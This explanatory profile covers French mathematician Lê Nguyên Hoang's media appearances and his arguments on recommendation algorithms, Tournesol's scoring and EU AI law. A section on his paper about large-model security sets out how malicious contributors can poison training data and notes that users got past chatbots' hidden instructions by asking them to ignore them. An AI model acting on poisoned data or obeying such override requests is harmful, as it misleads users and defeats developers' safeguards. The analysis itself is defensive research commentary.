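# Lê Nguyên Hoang on AI in French-language media

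## Who Hoang is and where he has spoken

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a French mathematician who works on the security of machine learning and explains mathematics and artificial intelligence to a general audience. He runs the YouTube channel Science4All and co-founded Tournesol, a non-profit project in which volunteers compare videos and software combines the comparisons into recommendations. He has also discussed AI in French-language broadcasts and podcasts since at least 2020. Much of that discussion is about recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or posts a platform shows each user. Interviewers have also asked him about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and about how the law should treat firms that build AI.

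### Career

According to Télécom Paris, his current employer, Hoang graduated from École Polytechnique, the engineering school near Paris, and earned a doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal, where he won a best-thesis award. His doctorate was in applied mathematics, according to *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, an older biography on his website. He then held a postdoctoral position at MIT, and in 2016 he joined EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne.

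Descriptions of his job at EPFL vary. The machine-learning conference AMLD, where he spoke in 2020, introduced him as a science communicator. SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, a speaker's page for a talk on Tournesol, describes him as both a communicator and a researcher in the security of AI algorithms, while Télécom Paris calls him a former postdoctoral researcher at EPFL. He seems to have done both communication and research. He ran video channels on computer science, and EPFL's *Le Nguyen Hoang* lists several papers he wrote with the computer scientists Rachid Guerraoui, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Sadegh Farhadkhani and others.

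After EPFL he spent some years in science communication, business and non-profit work. Since 2026 he has been an assistant professor at Télécom Paris, in its cybersecurity and cryptography team. He studies how malicious actors can "poison" recommendation systems and AI agents by corrupting the data these systems learn from, and he teaches defences against such attacks.

That background covers part of what interviewers ask him about. He can speak as a specialist on how an algorithm learns from people's clicks and judgments, and on how someone might manipulate it. Some of this applies to chatbots, because developers also tune language models on human choices between pairs of answers. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), a technical paper on scoring things from human judgments, cites a 2025 article that Hoang co-wrote, *On monotonicity in AI alignment*, alongside the 2017 work by Paul Christiano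 and colleagues that helped establish training on such choices. Hoang's training is in mathematics, so his claims about whether recommendations change elections, or whether a given law would slow down an industry, need support from people who study politics, economics or law.

The public knows Hoang mainly through Science4All, which he launched in April 2012 as a website where researchers could write for a wide readership. By his account, few of the friends who had promised articles delivered any, so he wrote most of it himself and gradually moved into video. The French channel had over 165,000 subscribers around the time of the 2020 conference. A later biography on My Podcast Data, a podcast catalogue, lists 240,000 subscribers, 19 million views and six books. His books include *La formule du savoir*, on Bayesian reasoning; *Turing à la plage*, written with Guerraoui; and *Le fabuleux chantier*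 (2019), written with El Mhamdi, on making AI "robustly beneficial".

### What he has at stake

Hoang criticises the recommendation algorithms of large platforms and promotes a rival to them, Tournesol. Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang* lists him as its co-founder and president. Tournesol is a non-profit, so his stake in it is more about reputation and research than money. Télécom Paris notes that its website and its feeds on the social network Bluesky rely heavily on algorithms from his own work. His talk for the SICT Doctoral School closely links his criticism of platforms to his case for Tournesol. The abstract begins with climate change, pandemics and social justice, turns to the need for good information, and presents Tournesol as a possible answer, with an invitation to help. However, the title includes a question mark, and the abstract promises to discuss the "many hurdles"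 in the way.

My Podcast Data describes Hoang as co-founder and chief executive of Calicarpa, a company that sells training and consulting in the security of machine-learning systems. That role gives him a commercial interest in clients believing that AI systems are insecure. The belief may well be correct, and Hoang also held research posts in the field, but his statements about how vulnerable AI products are are worth checking against evidence from people who do not sell security services. Télécom Paris mentions entrepreneurship only among his earlier activities and does not name the company, so his role at Calicarpa may have changed.

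Hoang has a tie to a large user of AI, the telecommunications company Orange, which created a Data and AI Ethics Council in 2021. ActuIA, a French trade publication, listed him among the council's eleven outside members, and Télécom Paris still describes him as a member. Stéphane Richard, then Orange's chairman and chief executive, chaired the council at its launch. The council sent its recommendations to the company's executive committee, which could accept or refuse them. According to Orange's *Le Conseil d'Ethique de la Data et de l'IA*, the council draws up an ethical framework that leaves aside regulatory obligations. It therefore deals with what a company chooses to do beyond the law, whereas Hoang's best-known legal proposal, a presumption of non-compliance, would bind companies. The seat could in principle make him gentler towards Orange or corporate self-regulation, but it gives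 him no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI.

### What a recommendation algorithm does

A platform such as YouTube holds far more videos than anyone could look through. When a user opens the app, software first narrows the catalogue to a manageable set of candidates, based on the user's subscriptions, past viewing and what similar users have watched. A statistical model then predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate, how many minutes they would watch and how likely they are to share it. The system combines these predictions into one score per video and displays the highest-scoring videos in order. It records what the user does next and uses that record in the next round of predictions.

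Clicks, minutes and shares are together called engagement, and the ranking depends on which of them the platform counts. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a user clicks on a lecture and, after a click, 12 minutes of viewing. For a clip of a quarrel, it predicts a 30% chance of a click and then 3 minutes of viewing. A platform that ranks by expected viewing time puts the lecture on top, with 1.2 minutes against 0.9 for the quarrel. A platform that ranks by clicks puts the quarrel on top, using the same predictions.

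The Amsterdam institute Waag singles out, in *Science4All*, its short guide to Hoang's videos, the idea that a recommendation algorithm solves an optimisation problem and that somebody chose what it optimises. The mathematics is hardly open to dispute. Waag's summary adds that optimising for engagement produces predictable harms, which is an empirical claim and the contested part of Hoang's case.

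### How Tournesol turns comparisons into scores

Tournesol uses deliberate judgments instead of engagement. A contributor states which of two videos is better, and by how much, on several quality criteria. Comparisons have a practical advantage over star ratings because one person's four stars may be another's two, while preferring one video to another means much the same from everybody.

*Tournesol* (2021), the project's own technical description, explains how the comparisons become scores. Every verified contributor *n* has a score for a video *v*, written θₙᵥ, and every video has one global score, ρᵥ. The algorithm looks for the set of scores that makes a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible. In outline, the loss has three parts:

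$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit with the comparisons} + \lambda \sum_{n,v} w_{nv}\,\text{distance}(\theta_{nv}, \rho_v) + \nu \times \text{size of the global scores}$$

The misfit term keeps each contributor's scores consistent with their own comparisons. If Anne prefers video A to B, and B to C, her scores should rank them A, B, C. If she also prefers C to A, no set of scores can satisfy all three judgments, so the algorithm chooses the scores that violate them least.

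The distance term ties individual scores to the global ones. λ sets how strongly contributors influence one another through the global score, and *w*ₙᵥ sets how much contributor *n* counts for video *v*. Without this term, Tournesol would have a private ranking for each person and nothing to recommend to the public. The last term, with weight ν, keeps the global scores near a neutral value so that a video with very little evidence does not rank at the top.

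The project also aims for what it calls strategyproof learning, in which a contributor cannot gain by exaggerating. Plain averaging doesn't achieve this. If five people honestly give a video 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the average is 3. If the person at 2 reports −20 instead, the average drops to −1.4. The median, the middle value, stays at 3 whatever that person reports. The choice of distance term therefore matters a great deal, because squared distances pull the global score towards the average and make it easy to move, while plain distances pull it towards the median.

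Visitors to the site can then give each quality criterion more or less weight and see a different list. This lets them partly choose what the list is optimized for, a choice that a commercial platform makes for its users.

Tournesol's scores still don't measure what society at large values. The contributors are volunteers, and people who volunteer to compare science videos are probably not typical viewers. Verification makes it harder for one person to vote many times, but it can't correct for who chooses to contribute. The details have also changed since 2021. *The Benefits of Diversity* cites a later Tournesol paper on letting anyone take part in governing algorithms, and studies how to combine comparisons with direct ratings.

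### The appearances

The list below is incomplete and has three entries. One is *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), from Avis d'experts, a Swiss site that collects academics' appearances on the public broadcasters RTS and RSI. The other two are episodes of *Le Futurologue*, Shaïman Thürler's interview podcast. The list has no newspaper article, nothing from Radio France, no interview about the book on algorithms that Hoang wrote with Jean-Lou Fourquet, and no entry dated 2025 or 2026. These gaps are not evidence that he stayed silent.

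| Date | Outlet | Format and length | Subject | What is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2020 | Swiss public broadcasting | Programme with El Mhamdi; length unknown | *Le fabuleux chantier* and beneficial AI | A listing with a short summary |
| Undated, probably 2023 or later | *Le Futurologue* | Full interview, over 1 h 26 min | Recommendation algorithms, regulation, OpenAI, a pause in AI | A list of chapters |
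| Undated | *Le Futurologue* | Full interview, over 1 h 22 min | Polarisation, conspiracy theories, Bitcoin | A list of chapters |

The names of the Swiss programme's two guests come from a related page, Avis d'experts' *How does artificial intelligence work?* (2023). The programme's two-sentence summary describes the book's theme and its authors' view that a coming "superintelligence" is a major issue. Hoang and El Mhamdi may have put it quite differently on air, since the summary condenses a book as well as a conversation. It shows that superintelligence was part of how the programme presented them in the spring of 2020, but not how much time they gave the subject or what they said when someone pressed them.

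My Podcast Data gives no dates for the two podcast episodes. The interview on recommendation algorithms has chapters on OpenAI, on what Hoang would do in chief executive Sam Altman's place, and on whether to pause AI. These topics suggest a date of 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous and an open letter in March 2023 had called for a pause. The biography published with the interview lists Tournesol and Calicarpa but no current university post, which would fit the years between EPFL and Télécom Paris. The same biography appears with the interview on polarisation and Bitcoin, so it doesn't show which interview came first.

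The chapter times at least show what was discussed and for how long. In the interview on recommendation algorithms, the longest chapter lasts nearly 21 minutes and covers competitiveness versus security, cybercrime and the presumption of non-compliance. The chapter on OpenAI lasts less than two and a half minutes, and the one on a pause a little over four. The interview on polarisation and Bitcoin covers a wider range of topics, including transhumanism, lobbying by large technology companies and the merits of YouTubers. Almost half an hour of it appears to be about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

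How much an appearance shows about Hoang's views depends on its format. Newspaper journalists typically quote one or two sentences from a longer talk, which can convey a single point but seldom the reasons behind it. Because Hoang did not choose the quotation, what it leaves out is weak evidence of his priorities. A programme about a new book gives the guests more time, but the discussion starts from their own framing. A podcast of an hour and a half has time for an argument, objections to it and replies. Thürler's chapter titles include several objections that a critic would want to hear: whether recommendation algorithms might be beneficial, why anyone should focus on them rather than on a future "super AI", and whether Hoang ought to aim for a message that more people can agree on.

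Long interviews are not necessarily challenging, though. Many episodes of *Le Futurologue* cover the risks of AI, with guests discussing deepfakes, existential risk and the campaign to pause AI development. In another episode, where Thürler answered audience questions, one person complained that the channel dwelt too much on the dangers of AI and too little on its potential.

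## Why he puts recommendation algorithms first

Hoang's case for giving recommendation algorithms priority over other kinds of AI is older than ChatGPT. He set out much of it in 2020, in a journal of medicine and philosophy, with El Mhamdi and Louis Faucon of EPFL. The same year he made related arguments on a forum for effective altruists. Taken together, these texts contain an argument in five steps:

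1. Recommendation algorithms decide much of what billions of people see.
2. Platforms build them to raise engagement.
3. What engages people often differs from what is true or important.
4. The difference harms health, public debate and safety.
5. People who worry about AI should therefore take these algorithms very seriously now, ahead of superintelligent systems that nobody has built.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

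### How much people watch because of recommendations

Hoang often supports the first step with the claim that 70% of YouTube views come from recommendations. Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi (2020), in *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health*, attribute the figure to Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer. Mohan gave it on a panel at the electronics fair CES on 10 January 2018, but he was talking about viewing time, not views. According to CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018), more than 70% of the time people spent watching came from recommendations. CNET first published a different number and corrected it that afternoon, but CBS News' *CES* (2018), a copy of the same report, still has 75%.

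Recommendations can account for different shares of watch time and views. If half of all views follow a recommendation and last 14 minutes on average, while the other half last 6 minutes, recommendations account for 70% of the time but only 50% of the views. Hoang's version may still be roughly right, but Mohan's statement doesn't establish it.

The number has other limits. It came from an executive promoting his product, without a published method, and it is now almost nine years old. It also describes how viewers reached a video, not what they would have watched without the suggestion. Someone who clicks on a suggested episode of a series they already follow might have searched for it anyway. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2018), 81% of YouTube users said they at least occasionally watched suggested videos, but only 15% said they did so regularly. That result is compatible with the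 executive's number if heavy viewers account for most of the watch time, or if people don't think of autoplay and the home page as suggestions.

Even a much lower share would be a lot of influence, since people watched more than a billion hours of YouTube a day, by CNET's count. Hoang (2020), in *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*, cites the same figure to argue that YouTube now plays a major role in communication. He has a personal stake, since his own science videos depend on YouTube's recommendations to find viewers.

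### Engagement and importance

The second step, that these algorithms are built to raise engagement, is the least controversial. YouTube depends on advertising, and at CES Mohan credited recommendations with keeping the average mobile session above 60 minutes. An Agence France-Presse explainer, which Le Courrier du Vietnam published as *Ce qu'il faut savoir sur les algorithmes derrière les réseaux sociaux* (2026), describes the algorithms as partly intended to keep users online longer. It also reports that Australia's Labor government has made them its new target. Raising engagement is the main aim, but that description oversimplifies the whole system, because platforms also use other signals, including viewer satisfaction surveys.

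Platforms mostly collect data on engagement, which makes it harder to measure whether engagement departs from what people value. Interviews give some idea of what the data leaves out. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people steer their feeds, describes users of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu who deliberately swiped past posts without marking them "Not interested". One worried that if many people used that button, a post might not reach those who needed it. Another skipped posts that they thought showed real aspects of society. A system that counts only clicks and viewing time would treat both users' swipes as signs that the posts had little value.

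Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for a group of users with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order, and asked the users about both. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. This supports Hoang's third step well for political content. His case is weaker for other subjects, since users were slightly happier overall with the algorithm's choices.

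Hoang's remedy is to use a different quantity in the ranking. Tournesol's default criterion is whether a video "should be largely recommended". *Tournesol* lists nine optional criteria, including "important and actionable" and "entertaining and relaxing". The following numbers are invented to show how such a judgment changes a ranking. Video A explains how to recognise a stroke and whom to call. Video B recounts a feud between two celebrities.

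| | Predicted watch time, out of 10 minutes | Judged importance, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Video A (stroke) | 2 | 9 |
| Video B (feud) | 6 | 3 |

Ranked by watch time, B comes first. Ranked by judged importance, A does. A platform could also mix the two, with a weight *a* between 0 and 1 on importance:

$$\text{score} = (1-a) \times \text{watch time} + a \times \text{importance}$$

Video A scores 2 + 7*a* and video B scores 6 − 3*a*, so they tie at *a* = 0.4, and A ranks first at any higher value. The platform can therefore put A first while still giving some weight to watch time, but it can expect four minutes less viewing each time it shows A instead of B. Because of that loss, Hoang and his co-authors want health agencies and other institutions to put pressure on the companies, and don't count on them to change the formula unprompted.

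### Mute news

Mute news is important information that too few people see. The concern is with what a feed leaves out rather than what it contains. In August 2021, for example, the UN's climate panel published a major report on the science of global warming, and the next day the football club Paris Saint-Germain signed Lionel Messi. The news of the signing was accurate, but a feed that ranked by predicted clicks would probably have placed it above the report for most people.

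Fact-checkers can do little about this, because they start from claims that are already circulating and so never see information that hardly circulates. Removing falsehoods doesn't automatically help that information either. If a false health video ranks first in someone's feed and a sound explanation ranks fortieth, deleting the video only moves the explanation to thirty-ninth, and the item with the next-highest predicted engagement takes first place.

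Hoang and colleagues add that true information can also mislead. They give the example of a patient who tried an alternative treatment and survived. The story may be entirely accurate and still leave viewers with a false belief about the treatment. A fact-checker could add context, but viewers would understand the problem better if they already knew why single cases prove little. The three authors write that such explanations currently drown in "a flood of junk news".

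The weak point is the word "important", because somebody has to decide what deserves more attention. In a February 2020 forum comment, Hoang pointed to a video by Bill Gates that had far fewer views than Gates's videos on subjects such as climate change. The algorithm could have neglected the video, but the title could also have been dull, or people could have seen the video on offer and chosen something else. To show that a ranking has silenced a subject, researchers would need to know how often the platform displayed the video, and companies rarely publish that.

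Recommendation algorithms are not the only cause, either. Editors ignored important subjects long before YouTube existed, and they still influence what spreads online. *Réseaux sociaux, utilisateurs sous influence* (2026), an article in the French human-rights league's magazine *Droits & Libertés*, describes a kind of laundering in which false stories start on social networks, gain legitimacy when traditional media repeat them, and then return to the networks and go viral. A better recommendation algorithm would interrupt only part of that cycle.

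### What experiments on feeds show

The fourth step, from engagement to social harm, needs evidence that rankings change the people who see them. Hoang and colleagues rely partly on a 2014 experiment in which Adam Kramer and colleagues altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week. Hoang and colleagues say that Facebook made a "tiny modification", removing 10% of negative posts, and that this led users to write more positive ones. The intervention was stronger than they describe, because each post with the targeted kind of emotional content had between a 10% and a 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of a given view of the feed. The effect was minute, with the share of positive words in people's own posts rising by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

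Hoang and colleagues argue that even a 1% difference has a huge impact when a message reaches billions of people. This is convincing for outcomes that add up, such as vaccinations, but less so for a slight change in vocabulary, which may make no practical difference to anyone. They also cite work on Google's advertisements in which changes in user behaviour took weeks or months to appear, so a one-week experiment could miss slow effects.

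Later researchers changed the ranking itself and ran longer studies. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers sampled more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and randomly switched some of them to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, which confirms that the usual ranking raises engagement. But they also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political polarisation didn't measurably change.

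This is the most awkward result for Hoang, but it doesn't refute him, because the experiment tested chronological order and he proposes ranking by considered judgments. Meta had also taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed probably contained less of it than usual. And an experiment that changes only some people's feeds can't detect what happens when politicians and video makers adapt to an algorithm that everyone uses.

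Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects on attitudes. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved them up or down. Participants' feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer such posts, and about two points colder when they saw more.

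In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine. People who switched away from it did not move back. If this asymmetry is general, turning an algorithm off may be a poor way to measure the effects it has already had, which could help explain the null result at Meta.

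In August 2026, 24matins reported another study of 715 X users in *Algorithme*, its running list of news about algorithms. The study found that X's algorithm pushes content that makes people angry, and that the effect is stronger for Democrats. This agrees with what Milli and colleagues found before much of X's redesign.

There is fair evidence that ranking can change political attitudes, usually by a modest amount, but it mostly concerns X, and Hoang talks mostly about YouTube. In the summer of 2018, Pew followed more than 170,000 chains of YouTube recommendations and found that they led to progressively longer and more popular videos. Pew used YouTube's public data interface, so these were not the personalised recommendations a real user would see, and the study didn't measure effects on viewers.

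These experiments also don't test the gravest harms on Hoang's list, which includes suicide and addiction. He and his co-authors accept that misinformation also spreads without recommendation algorithms, and they give the example of *Hold-Up*, a French conspiracy documentary about COVID-19. It spread on the video site Vimeo and through people sharing extracts, and it raised more than €180,000 on one crowdfunding site and €150,000 on another.

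### The same algorithms as an opportunity

Hoang doesn't want platforms to give up personalised recommendations. He criticises *The Social Dilemma*, the Netflix documentary on social media, for barely suggesting how much good the technology could do. He made this the subject of an online talk scheduled for 18 February 2021 in the Conférences de Montréal en éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, a lecture series on AI ethics. In the abstract, published in the announcement *Recommendation Algorithms as a Fantastic Opportunity for Good* (2021), he begins with misinformation, polarisation, outrage and other harms. He then proposes that the same systems could promote "quality information, therapeutic contents and epistemic hygiene", the last meaning good habits for forming beliefs. Because this was an academic event, the abstract shows how he framed the issue for that audience, not what he told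 journalists.

In their 2020 paper, Hoang and colleagues explain how this might work in public health. Different people respond to different messages, and recommendation algorithms already match content to people. They cite an experiment in which teenagers read brochures about obesity and then chose a snack as a thank-you. Of those who had read about its social risks, 65% took the healthy snack, compared with 55% of those who had read about its health risks. A platform could test many such messages at once using a multi-armed bandit, a method that starts by showing every version, then shows the more successful ones more often as results come in, while still trying the others occasionally.

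The authors also report that such campaigns can backfire. In one randomised trial, the French slogan about eating five fruits and vegetables a day had a negative effect on what teenagers ate, possibly because it made the junk-food advertisement before it seem more acceptable. This supports their call for testing and means a well-meaning platform could do very large-scale harm before anyone noticed.

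Viewers may also ignore the recommendations. *OtherTube* (2022) showed 41 YouTube users recommendations meant for strangers, and 25 of them said they had passed over videos because the subject didn't interest them. Strangers' recommendations are a crude substitute for videos that someone has judged important, but the result suggests that putting a good video at the top of the list doesn't ensure that people will watch it. In the illustration above, most people might scroll past the video on strokes.

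There is also a political objection that an algorithm that can persuade teenagers to eat apples can presumably persuade adults to vote for a particular candidate. Hoang's answer is to let many people judge what deserves promotion, which is the reason for Tournesol. However, when Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted, it contained less anger and hostility but was possibly more of an echo chamber, because people rated posts from their own side more highly.

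Hoang may also have made the hopeful half of the argument on Swiss radio or television. Avis d'experts lists an item with him dated 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its title, *AI against misinformation*, presents AI as a remedy. The item belongs to the French-language programme *Ça n'a pas de science!*, which suggests that RTS broadcast it. The caption describes the programme as a scientific look at social issues but doesn't report what Hoang said.

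### Recommendation algorithms or superintelligence

An obvious objection to the fifth step is that advanced AI is a more urgent danger. If a system far more capable than people escaped their control, the damage could be permanent, and bad video recommendations seem minor by comparison. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that is sympathetic to work on recommendations, also raises the possibility that companies and researchers may fix the algorithms anyway. In that case, someone with limited time would do more good by working on problems that nobody else is likely to solve.

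Hoang disputes that others have the problem under control. In February 2020 he noted that even people who had tried to estimate its size had little confidence in their estimates, and that most of the scientists he had in mind didn't know what "alignment" meant (making an AI system pursue what people actually want). His reply has some merit, but it's a weak guide to priorities, because uncertainty about a project's value can mean either that people have neglected it or that it's worth little.

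Hoang also makes a more ambitious reply, that recommendation algorithms and superintelligence are not separate subjects. He starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system's intelligence and its goal can vary independently. A recommendation algorithm has a simple goal, such as maximising viewing time. If the thesis is right, the simplicity of that goal does not limit how capable the system could become, and nothing rules out a recommendation algorithm developing into artificial general intelligence. He adds that readers who reject the thesis should ignore the argument.

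Even readers who accept the thesis need not share his priority, because it implies that a superintelligent recommendation algorithm is possible, not that one is likely. Since 2020 the most general AI systems have come from language models, not from video rankings. A better argument for his priority is that recommendation algorithms already affect billions of people, so researchers can study a real system with a badly chosen goal and test their corrections on it. The dangers of advanced AI may also be mute news, a subject that too few people hear about, in which case the algorithms that distribute attention affect whether society deals with those dangers at all. Both arguments are reasons to work on the two problems together, but they don't show that recommendations should come first, and the case for putting them first weakens as more powerful systems become less hypothetical.

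Shaïman Thürler asked Hoang why anyone should focus on recommendation algorithms in an interview on *Le Futurologue* that probably dates from 2023 or later. The chapter list on My Podcast Data shows about five minutes on that question, a little over six on "super AI" versus recommendation AI, and almost four on when AI will reach human level. The list doesn't include Hoang's answers, so it doesn't show when he expected human-level AI. His priority doesn't imply that he thought such systems were far off or harmless. The Swiss programme of April 2020 presented a coming superintelligence as a major issue for him and El Mhamdi, in the same year that he was urging effective altruists to work on YouTube.

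## ChatGPT, AI companies and the law

On 16 January 2023, less than seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the French daily *Aujourd'hui en France* put the chatbot on its front page. *Ce qui se cache derrière ChatGPT* (Licata Caruso and Berrod, 2023) quoted several experts on its risks, including Hoang. He called ChatGPT a very effective tool for producing text, especially for people who don't care much whether the information is reliable.

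ChatGPT's underlying model had learned to continue a text with words likely to come next, and an invented book title can fit a sentence as well as a real one. ChatGPT also couldn't look anything up at the time. The journalists pointed out that its training data stopped in 2021, so it could not say who had won the World Cup in Qatar. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, gave a similar warning in the same article, so Hoang's doubts were not unusual.

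Chatbots are much more reliable in late 2026. They search the web and run code to check their calculations, and the best do expert work in mathematics and programming. When a program can verify an answer, the user doesn't have to trust the model. Summaries of contracts or long meetings can't be checked this way, and models still sometimes get them wrong while sounding just as confident. Hoang's remark no longer describes ChatGPT in general, but it's still a fair warning to anyone who uses its answers without reading them.

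He also warned that OpenAI could collect data on its users if more people used ChatGPT at work, for example to write emails. Nobody else in the article raised this. A draft email can contain a client's name, a price or a colleague's illness, and pasting it into the chatbot sends all of that to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI now lets individuals opt out of having their conversations used for training, and by default it doesn't train on what business customers enter, but it still receives the text in both cases. The warning is most relevant to employees who use a personal account for work, since their employer has no contract with OpenAI and may not know they are using ChatGPT.

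### Why large models are hard to secure

Hoang also has a technical reason to distrust large models. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), which he wrote with El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and four other researchers, argues that nobody can make such a model both highly accurate and secure. The argument depends on three assumptions about how developers train these models. The paper first appeared before ChatGPT, and a later version discusses ChatGPT and GPT-4.

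Most of the data used to train language models comes from ordinary users, and nobody has verified it. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the books in the world have perhaps 10 trillion. A billion people who each type 300 words a day produce about 1,000 trillion words in a decade. Developers who want more text therefore turn to the web and social media. Half of the training data for PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, consisted of social media conversations, and only 4% came from Wikipedia. Many news sites have since blocked the programs that collect training data, which makes good text harder to get.

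The second assumption is that the most accurate models memorise much of their training data, which requires a huge number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. The third is that people write very different things. For example, they complete "vaccines are" in incompatible ways, so a malicious contributor can be hard to tell from a sincere one with unusual opinions.

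To derive a theorem from these assumptions, the authors treat training as repeated averaging. Each person's data yields a small proposed change to the parameters, and the software averages these changes. They argue that nobody can train a large model securely without a secure way to compute an average.

A small example shows the difficulty. Ten people each give a number from 0 to 9, and one of the ten is an impostor. Nine of them answer 0 and one answers 9. If the person who said 9 is the impostor, the honest average is 0. If one of the others is, the honest average is 9 divided by 9, which is 1. The software sees the same ten numbers either way, so it has to give the same estimate. The best it can do is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in both cases. In general, with *N* contributors of whom *f* are malicious, every method has a worst case in which

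$$\text{error} \ge \frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the furthest that any contribution can lie from the centre of the permitted range. In the example Δ is 4.5, which gives an error of 0.5. More malicious contributors or more varied honest ones make the error larger.

The paper's other theorem is about privacy. A training method is differentially private if removing any one person's data hardly changes the resulting model, so that nobody can work out from the model what that person wrote. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. According to the paper, the squared error grows roughly as *d*²/*N*², where *d* is the number of parameters and *N* the number of people. An accurate model therefore needs data from far more people than it has parameters, but a model with a trillion parameters has more than a hundred for each person alive.

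These results are weaker than they look. Both add up the errors over all the parameters, so the totals become very large even when each parameter is only slightly off. The authors calculate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, the squared error can't fall below a million. That is an error of 1,000, but on their assumptions a single contribution can be as large as a million, so the average moves by 0.1% of that maximum. The error required by the privacy result is also small relative to the size of a contribution. It is roughly √*d*/*N*, or one part in a thousand for a trillion parameters and a billion users, before allowing for how strict the privacy requirement is. An attacker might still do a lot of damage with a small shift, for instance by concentrating it on one politician or one vaccine, but the theorems don't show how much.

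Results about averages also don't automatically apply to real models. The authors cite a proof that corrupted data can do as much harm as corrupting the averaging directly, but the proof covers much simpler models, such as linear regression. They accept that training can resist poisoning if most contributors are honest and everyone's data is alike and plentiful. Their case against language models therefore depends heavily on how much people's data differs.

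The paper is more convincing on the limits of the usual safeguards. Developers fine-tune a model on better examples, give it hidden instructions to behave well, and test it before release. Users have got around the hidden instructions just by asking the chatbot to ignore them. Testers can't try every possible input either, since 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new. Differential privacy also has a limit that adding more noise can't remove. If parents discuss their child's health in emails, removing the child's own data doesn't keep that information private.

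Hoang and his co-authors make a good case that developers can't currently guarantee the security of large models. Their stronger conclusion, that these models "are bound to be dangerous", also depends on how often attacks succeed and how much harm they do. Others share the general concern without going as far. In Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI and cybersecurity*, Thomas Le Goff of Télécom Paris, who studies European AI law, said in October 2025 that AI brings "unprecedented vulnerabilities" into everyday systems and that cybersecurity is a major challenge for regulating AI.

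### The presumption of non-compliance

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want regulators to treat every large AI model as illegal until its developer shows that it complies with existing law, such as the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the rules against discrimination. Developers would have to obtain a certificate before selling a model, through a process involving independent and well-funded public agencies. They say nearly all mature industries work this way, and give aircraft, medicines, food and cars as examples.

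Suppose a chatbot occasionally reveals private phone numbers from its training data. If the law relies on penalties after harm, the company can start selling the chatbot immediately, and it stays on the market unless somebody notices the leaks, documents them and persuades an authority to act. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the developer has to show before the first sale that the model protects personal data well enough, and can't sell it if the evidence is inconclusive.

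The two systems therefore differ most when evidence is missing, which the authors think is usually the case. Companies have become more secretive about their models, and civil society often "lacks funds, time, expertise and/or data" to prove a violation. The company has the training data and can run any test it wants, so it can produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else.

Part of this is already law in Europe, where the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. But they don't generally need approval before launching a product, so the certificate is the more radical part of the proposal.

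### How EU law compares

The Digital Services Act is further from Hoang's proposal than the AI Act is. It requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation algorithms, as Faverjon sets out in *Comment les algorithmes de recommandation apprennent et utilisent les préférences politiques*. It also bars them from using sensitive data, such as political opinions, to target advertisements. Very large platforms must carry out a yearly assessment of the risks they create, reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. They must also assess any new feature likely to affect those risks critically before launching it, but they do this themselves and don't need permission to launch.

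The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages (Ho-Dac, 2024, *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*). Its requirements depend on the level of risk. Maurel (2026) lists transparency, documentation, the reduction of systemic risks and a policy for respecting copyright among the duties of providers.

The rules on high-risk systems come closest to a presumption of non-compliance. Alain Bensoussan Avocats' *Règlement européen intelligence artificielle* (2024) sets out two conditions for AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, to count as high-risk. The AI must be the product itself or one of its safety components, and the law must already require the product to pass an outside body's assessment before it goes on sale. A second group of high-risk systems covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and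 credit scoring, where providers mostly assess their own systems.

Under the Act, a general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT is not automatically high-risk. Its provider must document it and publish a summary of the training data, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This triggers extra duties, but the provider can still release the model without a certificate.

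| Rule | What the company must do before release | Who decides whether it can release |
|---|---|---|
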